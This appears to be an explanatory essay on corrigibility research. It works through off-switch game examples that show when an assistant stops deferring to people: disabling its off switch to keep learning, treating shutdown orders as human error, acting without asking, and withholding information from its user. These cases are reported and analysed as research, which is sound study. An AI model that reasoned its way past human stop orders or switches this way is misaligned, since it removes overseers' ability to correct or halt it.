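Take the action from the earlier examples, worth +10 if it is good and −12 if it is bad. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, refusing a good action or allowing a bad one. If the assistant gives the action a probability p of being good, its expected rewards are

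acting at once: 10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12

letting the human decide: 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 12(1 − p) = 10.2p − 1.2

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Let the human decide | Value of deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 4.92 | +3.72 |
| 80% | 5.60 | 6.96 | +1.36 |
| 91.5% | 8.14 | 8.14 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.78 | 8.90 | −0.88 |

The two rewards are equal when 11.8p = 10.8, which puts p at about 91.5 per cent. Above that, the assistant does better by acting without asking. In 1,000 decisions at 99 per cent confidence, about 990 actions would be good and 10 bad. The human would stop nine of the bad ones, saving 108 points, but she would also block 99 good ones, losing 990.

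The crossing point rises if the human is more reliable or the stakes are higher. It is 99.2 per cent if the human errs 1 per cent of the time. It is 99.9 per cent if the human errs 10 per cent of the time and a bad action loses 1,000 points instead of 12. It reaches 100 per cent only if the human never errs.

An assistant can quickly become confident enough to act without asking. This human is nine times as likely to approve a good action as a bad one, so a single approval raises the assistant's confidence that the action is good from 60 to 93 per cent. If the same choice comes up again, an assistant that considers only the decision at hand won't ask, because her first answer was so informative that it has less to learn from a second.

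### Fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this a general objection to basing deference on uncertainty. In its example, people tell a machine to accept shutdown because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The machine would do better to learn what they know and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has all the evidence it can get, it has no further reason to defer. Any remaining uncertainty doesn't change this, because the machine will maximise the average over the remaining possibilities as if that average were a fixed goal.

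A machine that expects to learn later may also resist shutdown now. Suppose the assistant in the example is only 60 per cent confident that the action is good. It could disable the switch, watch the human until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide. If watching did not reduce the payoff, this plan would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 4.92, so the assistant would disable the switch even though its confidence is far below the crossing point.

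If designers tried to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn its goal from people, it would also learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch, so it would have no reason to let them use it.

Stuart Russell disputed the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an uncertain assistant acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. Its insistence on observing hardly matters if doing so is certain to be harmless. If observing might do harm, for example because the assistant is blocking a railway line, the assistant can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. Russell added that an assistant could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one.

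Yudkowsky replied that the assistant stops gathering evidence once doing so is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. The average of the goals it still considers possible could then be far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether an assistant can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that it can't correct.

The example with human error supports part of each position. Russell's claim that the assistant asks unless it is already certain holds only if the human never makes mistakes. With a 10 per cent error rate, the assistant stops asking once it is 91.5 per cent confident. But whether this is bad for the human depends on whether the assistant's confidence is justified.

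### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that learns from the orders it receives. At each step, the human orders an action and the assistant decides whether to obey. The human knows the goal but doesn't always order the best action. The paper measures how often the assistant obeys and how much reward it gains compared with one that always obeys.

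An assistant that has a correct model and acts on its updated belief provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The assistant that acts on its belief follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten possible actions per step, this assistant obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the human made more mistakes, the assistant eventually gained more by overruling her, but it learned more slowly because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

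This suggests a reply to the problem of fully updated deference. If the assistant's belief is right, acting alone is better for the human too. When 99 per cent of its actions really are good, asking her would lose 0.88 points per decision, and the loss would be hers as much as the assistant's. A person who insisted on deciding would keep control but get worse results by her own standards.

The danger is misplaced confidence. If the assistant is just as confident but only 60 per cent of such actions are good, it still acts alone and loses 3.72 points per decision, more than four times what justified confidence gained. The human can't tell justified from misplaced confidence by watching the assistant, because it has stopped asking in both cases. She needs the off switch mainly when the confidence is misplaced, which is also when the assistant, by its own estimate, has no reason to let her use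 it.

Milli and colleagues also found that an assistant obeys too little if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and it can then do worse than one that always obeys. For example, an assistant might assume that its owner cares only about price when she chooses a hotel. She prefers the middle-priced of three hotels because it is quiet, and orders the assistant to book it. Under the assistant's assumption, she should want either the cheapest hotel or the most expensive, so it can explain her order only as a mistake.

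They propose a trial period in which the assistant obeys every order and checks whether any goal in its model would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, it keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations, a ten-order trial raised the reward when the model was missing something and did not reduce long-run reward when it wasn't. They recommend that assistants eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

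### Answers the assistant doesn't trust or doesn't want

An assistant may stop deferring even if people very rarely give the wrong answer. In a variant of the hotel example, Neth supposes that a booking's worth to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. The owner wants the hotel with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and otherwise it is worth −5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

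0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In the +10/−12 example, an assistant that was also 90 per cent confident would do better to defer up to an error rate of nearly 12 per cent. The threshold is lower for the hotel because an unwanted booking loses only 5 points on average, so refusing it prevents little harm, while a mistaken refusal loses 45.

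Wrong answers can have causes other than carelessness. Neth mentions noisy communication, lying, self-deception and misstating one's wishes for strategic reasons. An assistant designed to ignore these possibilities would do badly at many useful tasks because its view of people would be naive.

If the owner answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time, the hotel assistant would book the hotel even after a "no", because there is still a 15.5 per cent chance that the owner wants it, and booking is worth 2.8 on average. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the assistant started with a sensible prior. Neth argues that a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward function. The off-switch game makes deference safe from errors in the prior only if the human's answers are always right.

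A stronger signal could restore the incentive to defer. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are. In the earlier example, the assistant is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, and the action is worth +10 if good and −12 if bad. An ordinary refusal, wrong 10 per cent of the time, leaves the assistant 92 per cent sure, and going ahead is still worth about 8.2. But if the human can also give an emphatic warning, and does so for half of all bad actions but only one good action in 1,000, the warning leaves the assistant only 17 per cent sure. It then stops, because going ahead is worth about −8.4.

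An emphatic warning helps only if it comes before the assistant acts and the assistant knows that false alarms are rare. If the assistant believes that people often panic over nothing, it can dismiss even an emphatic warning. Thorstad thinks further argument is needed to show that machines will be so confused about human wishes, or so indifferent to them, that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

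Neth also questions whether the assistant will want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the assistant maximises expected reward and is certain to update its belief correctly. An agent that follows a decision theory giving extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse free information because the information might mislead it. An agent that represents its uncertainty as a range of probabilities instead of a single number can also prefer not to know.

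Correct updating is a demanding assumption too. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general, so a real assistant will at best approximate it. Neth shows that an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, rationally turn down free information. These results show that deference can fail, but not how often. Neth replies that one failure could be catastrophic if the assistant's action were irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to dismiss.

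### When the assistant sees what the human can't

So far the human has known everything the assistant knows, as well as her own wishes. But a capable assistant may have read far more of the relevant material than the person it works for. Garber and colleagues changed the off-switch game so that each player has some private information. They found that the assistant sometimes does best by deciding without the human, even when she is perfectly rational and the two share every reward.

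In their example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code for the job, which turns out to be either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

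| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The payoff is 0 if the code isn't run. Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code earns +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code earns +5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the human refuses it. The average over the four cases is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, the best the pair can achieve without talking. Always asking loses the +3, because the human on version 1.0 can't tell helpful legacy code from modern code that would crash her computer.

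In the better plan, a human who knows how the assistant behaves can also infer from being asked that the code is modern. Even though the assistant is uncertain which system she has and she answers without error, it still has a reason to bypass her half the time.

If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she would run it only in the +3 and +5 cases, for an average of 2. The assistant could then always defer without losing anything. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. If instead the human can communicate everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to defer.

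Partial communication has a less predictable effect on deference. More information or messages never reduce the payoff of the best joint plan, but they can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one extra message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. In a variant of the file game, the assistant always waits if the human knows only the first digit of her system's version number. If she knows the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

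This happens because better information lets the players single out new sets of cases in which to run the code. To run it in the best of these sets, the assistant may have to act alone in some cases and wait in others. A designer who gave people a little more information to make an assistant more deferential could therefore make it less deferential.

Garber and colleagues also studied a human who decides from her own information and infers nothing from being asked. Giving her more information could still make the assistant defer less, and in some games it lowered the payoff. An assistant that could choose what such a person sees might therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed.

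In all these games, the assistant bypasses the human only when doing so raises the payoff they share. If the payoff captures everything she cares about, she has no reason to object. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not capture everything, and they leave open how often games like these arise in practice. The problem wouldn't show up in the Minecraft building game, because the human sees the same blocks as the assistant and also sees the plan. A programming assistant that has read thousands of files its user has never opened is closer to the file game. It can describe much of what it has found to the user, but rarely all of it.

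### Making deference outrank the task

Some proposals give the assistant a reason to defer that remains when it becomes confident. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five scores. They reward, in descending priority, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

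To see the principle in its simplest form, suppose the assistant is scored only on deference and the task. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, with a weight of 13, and the task has a weight of 1. Waiting then earns 26 more points for deference than acting alone. In the running example, task rewards range from −12 to +10, so they differ by at most 22. The assistant therefore waits however confident it is and however often the human errs.

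The drawback is that the human's mistakes now go uncorrected. When the assistant is justifiably 99 per cent confident, always waiting earns 0.88 points less per decision than acting alone. In the file game, always waiting lowers the payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the players can't talk. But Nayebi lets the assistant send messages and rewards it for making them true. If the assistant reports which kind of code it has, the payoff rises to 2 and waiting no longer reduces it.

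Nayebi proves that an assistant with this design always defers in a one-round game, whatever each player can see, if the task reward has a known limit. Guaranteeing that the human benefits also requires that she refuse whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown not be harmful on average. Without such conditions, an assistant could defer to someone who approves harmful actions.

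If a network learns the five scores, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. For the one-round game, this bound assumes that the learned total is close to the true one in every possible situation, including those missing from the training data. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain unsolved. Only proofs support the design, so it is still unknown whether a trained network would keep the priorities in order.

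Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, go further and give shutdown instructions absolute priority. The assistant compares plans by task reward only if they respect the instruction equally well. No amount of task reward can then justify evading shutdown, so the design doesn't need a limit on that reward. The priority has to depend on what the human says, since she wants the assistant to stop only when she tells it to. The researchers concede that this is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

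Benavoli and colleagues also argue that assistants should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person may be unable to rank two options. RLHF often makes people choose between two answers. Someone who can't compare them may choose one today and the other tomorrow, which looks like error to the assistant. As the +10/−12 example shows, an assistant has less reason to defer to people if it thinks they often err. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't choose and have the assistant represent that inability directly. This removes one source of apparent error but not real mistakes, so they still require the assistant to be uncertain about what people want.

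Another proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to build agents with incomplete preferences. These agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent cares how well it does in a run of a given length but doesn't prefer longer or shorter runs, so it has nothing to gain by delaying shutdown. *The Veto Variable* exempts these agents from its argument about human override because that argument assumes complete preferences.

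This idea has some experimental support. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds where an agent could collect coins and press a button to postpone shutdown. The reward encouraged agents to choose each available run length equally often and to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

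An agent like this still postpones shutdown in some runs, because it chooses the length at random. It also gives up reward when more time would be useful. If a short run allowed 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chose each half the time would average 50.5, while an ordinary agent would learn to take the long run and collect 100. Thorstad considers this too large a loss to accept without better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters. The experiment used agents with a known goal of collecting coins, so it didn't test whether an assistant can stay neutral about shutdown while learning what a person wants.

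## What happens when the assistant's model of the human is wrong?

An assistant that treats orders as evidence will obey an order only if its model lets that order change its decision. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can prevent the order from changing it.

In Carey's example, the goal θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. The assistant is given a formula for the reward but not the value of θ. In one case out of ten, the formula has a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the faulty assistant calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

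Suppose θ is 1 and the human orders a shutdown. An assistant with the right formula would infer that the risky action is harmful and stop. The faulty assistant can also update its belief about θ, but it rates the risky action as good for both values. It can therefore only attribute the order to one of the human's occasional mistakes, and it goes ahead. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, because the assistant assigns zero probability to the action being bad. A faulty formula and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of games and lose 50 points each time, which averages to a loss of 2.5 points per game across all games. No game can earn more than 2 points, so the human and assistant lose points on average however well the human plays.

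A wrong human model can have the same effect even if the assistant has the right formula and is uncertain about the goal. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −12, and the assistant is 90 per cent sure it is good. The assistant trained with simulated people who gave the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, but its owner is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. When she says stop, its confidence falls to 86 per cent, and it expects to gain 6.9 points by continuing. With the correct error rate, its confidence would fall to 8 per cent, and it would expect to lose 10.2 points by continuing.

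Carey considers several repairs. Programming the assistant to obey every shutdown order restores a positive average in the example, but a faulty assistant will then avoid any situation where the human can give one. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound assistant switch itself off, so it does nothing useful. Another repair is to give the assistant, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This fails if avoiding the switch brings even a slight gain, for example because the assistant can use the switch's parts for something else.

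Carey also finds a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, during which the assistant obeys all orders and checks whether its model can explain them. Suppose the assistant's software treats two different actions as identical and always carries out the worse one. The human keeps ordering the better action, the assistant's model predicts every order, and the assistant passes its own check. If the better action is shutting down, the assistant will then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

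Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that people can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions is wrong. The assistant should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a co-author replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is true, but people need an off switch mainly for cases where something else has already gone wrong.

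### A belief that the human can't change

An assistant can also become impossible to correct even if its programming has no errors. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a literal assistant, which assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. In their example, a human and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

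Suppose the human wants the wide shape, to which the assistant gives a prior probability b. Her most telling move is to place a block at the side. Someone working alone on the wide shape would always do this. Someone working alone on the tall shape could start with either block, so the literal assistant expects her to choose the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the wide shape becomes

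b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is one third. The assistant still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it completes it by placing the last block on top. If the human had started on top instead, the assistant would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and placed its block at the side, so she gets the tall shape wherever she starts.

This happens whenever b is below one third, because the assistant's belief then stays below one half. Assuming the human is more rational doesn't help, since the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake. The limit arises because every good first move for the wide shape is also a good first move for the tall one. More generally, if an action is one of k equally good moves for the true goal and one of m for the only alternative, the belief can't rise above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

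The literal assistant's inference is correct if people act as if alone. It builds the wrong shape for the one person in five who wants the wide one, but it couldn't do better on average with people who act this way. It wrongly rules out the possibility that someone might choose a move to tell it something.

### Reading actions as signals

A pragmatic assistant assumes that the human chooses her actions partly to inform it. It interprets each action by modeling a person who is dealing with a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, and calculating which action would serve that person best.

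Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model these mistakes with a formula in which better replies are more likely. At the noise level they use for most of their calculations, and with b = 0.2, the imagined literal assistant replies to a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it mistakenly adds another on top 12 per cent of the time. The person's expected rewards are then:

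| What the person wants | She places a block at the side | She places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the wide shape should therefore choose the side. For someone building the tall shape alone, the side and the top are equally good, but with the literal assistant they should choose the top, because the assistant is more likely to respond correctly to a top block. The pragmatic assistant concludes that a side block means the wide shape and places the last block at the side too.

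Without the imagined mistakes, the human's choice would carry no information. A literal assistant that always gave its preferred reply would build the tall shape after either move, so neither move would be better than the other.

In the ideal case, the pragmatic assistant becomes certain of the goal after one move, starting from any prior that gives both shapes some probability. This requires the human to always pick the better move, however small its advantage. With b = 0.2, a side block raises the assistant's belief in the wide shape above one half only if people who want the tall shape choose the side less than 1/4 as often as people who want the wide one. With b = 0.01, they must choose it less than 1/99 as often. A strong enough wrong prior can therefore prevent a person who sometimes picks the worse move from correcting a pragmatic assistant.

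### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in what they call action-separable games. In such a game, the human's best moves for one goal are never her best moves for another, so each goal has its own signal. After she signals, the pair can still get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

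The proof is that after the signal, the assistant knows the goal, so the pair then gets as much reward as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any pair of policies can get.

A program can check whether a game has these properties, and find the signals, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. It must first compute how well a fully informed pair would do, which is much easier than solving an ordinary assistance game.

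The class excludes many games of interest. Since each goal needs its own signal, a game can't have more goals than the human has actions. The Minecraft building game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so no single move could identify the house. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't cover signals that only narrow down the goal, which they leave to future work. They tested their method only by calculation on the two-shape task, without people or neural networks.

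They call the pragmatic assistant corrigible because the human can convey and achieve either goal, whatever the assistant believed at first. This differs from accepting shutdown, which the task doesn't include. It also depends on the true goal being one the assistant considers possible, so Carey's faulty assistant would go ahead however cleverly the human signalled.

### People who aren't signalling

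A pragmatic assistant has the opposite weakness, which is that it can read a message into an action that wasn't meant as one. Someone who wants the tall shape may put her first block at the side without thinking about the assistant, and the pragmatic assistant will then build the wide shape. If one person in five wants the wide shape, the average rewards are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
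|---|---|---|
| Person who signals | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Person who acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Here the pragmatic assistant does better on average only if more than half of people signal.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in every game with a shared reward, a literal assistant working with a person who signals does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant working with a person who acts as if alone. The signalling person has adapted to the literal assistant, so the two do at least as well as they would if she acted as if alone. A pragmatic assistant can't do better than a literal one with someone who acts as if alone, because the literal assistant is by definition the best response to that person.

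They then tested both assistants on recordings of 60 people crossing a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either harmless or lost the person 2 points, and the assistant had to infer from the route which colours were harmless. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route, and others played only for themselves. The literal assistant inferred the colours more accurately for both groups, although its lead was not statistically significant for people who were trying to teach.

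The likely reason is that people don't teach the way the model assumes. Only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone acting alone. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at 90 per cent. People must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

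Giving the pragmatic assistant a human model that predicted people better did not make its inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in an example with two goals and three actions. Two of the actions each reveal the goal, and the third is ambiguous. One model gives the recorded actions four times the probability that the other does, because it is more accurate about how often people take a revealing action. That accuracy doesn't improve inference, since a revealing action identifies the goal under either model. The other model gives more accurate probabilities for the goals after the ambiguous action, so it assigns a higher probability to the true goals overall. The cross entropy scores that Laidlaw and colleagues gave their human models measure only prediction, so they can't show which model an assistant will learn the most from.

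Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so gives them more control over the result. This is true in the two-shape task. People who want the tall shape can learn to start on top after one disappointment, but with the literal assistant, people who want the wide shape can't learn anything that would help them. However, Milli and Dragan's objection is about how well the pair does, and greater control doesn't answer that objection for people who haven't yet learned the signals. The pragmatic assistant seems the better choice if people will use it often and mistakes do little harm. The argument for it is much weaker if a single misunderstanding could do lasting damage.

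### Training with one human model or many

These proofs concern ideal players, so they can only suggest what to expect from a neural network. AssistanceZero trained with one fixed human model that hardly teaches, so it should be closer to a literal assistant than a pragmatic one. If so, it may give too little weight to actions that people intend as signals. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, but they didn't test whether it responds differently to people who are trying to teach it.

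The limit on belief should matter less in the building game than in the two-shape task because the human acts many times. If she made three moves, each twice as likely under the true goal as under the alternative, the literal assistant's belief in the true goal would rise from 20 per cent to 33, then 50, then 67. She can also break a misplaced block. But the assistant wouldn't have time to learn from these actions if its next action were irreversible.

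Training with several human models is one possible remedy. Mathematically, the assistant is still learning a best response to a single human model, which first draws a type of person at random and then acts as that type would. The assistant has to infer the type as well as the goal. In the two-shape task, if 60 per cent of people signal and the rest act as if alone, a side block raises the assistant's belief in the wide shape from 20 to 56 per cent, so it should place the last block at the side.

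Experiments on cooperation suggest that training with partners who play in varied styles helps networks cooperate with unfamiliar ones. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that play in different styles, then trained networks to cooperate with them. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together, they kept the number of training partners at eight but varied the number of distinct styles. With one or two styles, every network scored about zero with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, networks scored much higher with their worst partner, averaging up to 39.

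However, the results varied greatly between runs. In the main comparison on Overcooked, the score with the worst partner averaged 31 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 45. All the test partners were programs, and neither player had a hidden goal.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) tests its method, GOAT, with people. GOAT combines a generative model of partners with adversarial training, which looks for partners that the network handles badly. On the more complex of two Overcooked layouts, GOAT did 38 per cent better with new human players than the previous best method, but there was no significant difference on the simpler one.

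A wider range of human models can't correct a mistake they all share, such as leaving out something people care about. In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one participant argues that it is impossible to eliminate errors from human models, and suggests keeping uncertainty over many models or finding methods of inference that don't need a human model.

The human and the assistant could also develop a shared convention as they work together. In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human changes policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, and neither starts with a fixed model of the other. But the assistant sees the true reward after every round. With a real person, it would have to rely on her judgement of the result, which again raises the problem that raters can be fooled.

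Training with a variety of partners could also make an assistant less willing to stop. Suppose half of its training partners give the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time. A stranger then tells it to stop an action that it is 90 per cent sure is good. Because the assistant can't yet tell which kind of person is giving the order, its confidence falls only to 70 per cent, and it expects to gain 3.4 points by continuing. If the stranger is one of the reliable people, continuing leads to an expected loss of 10.2 points.

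Designers could reduce this risk by varying how the simulated people build while keeping their stop orders reliable. The assistant would then learn to trust a stop order from anyone, which is safe only if real people's stop orders are also reliable. No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant on a range of human models and then tested whether it obeys a stop order.
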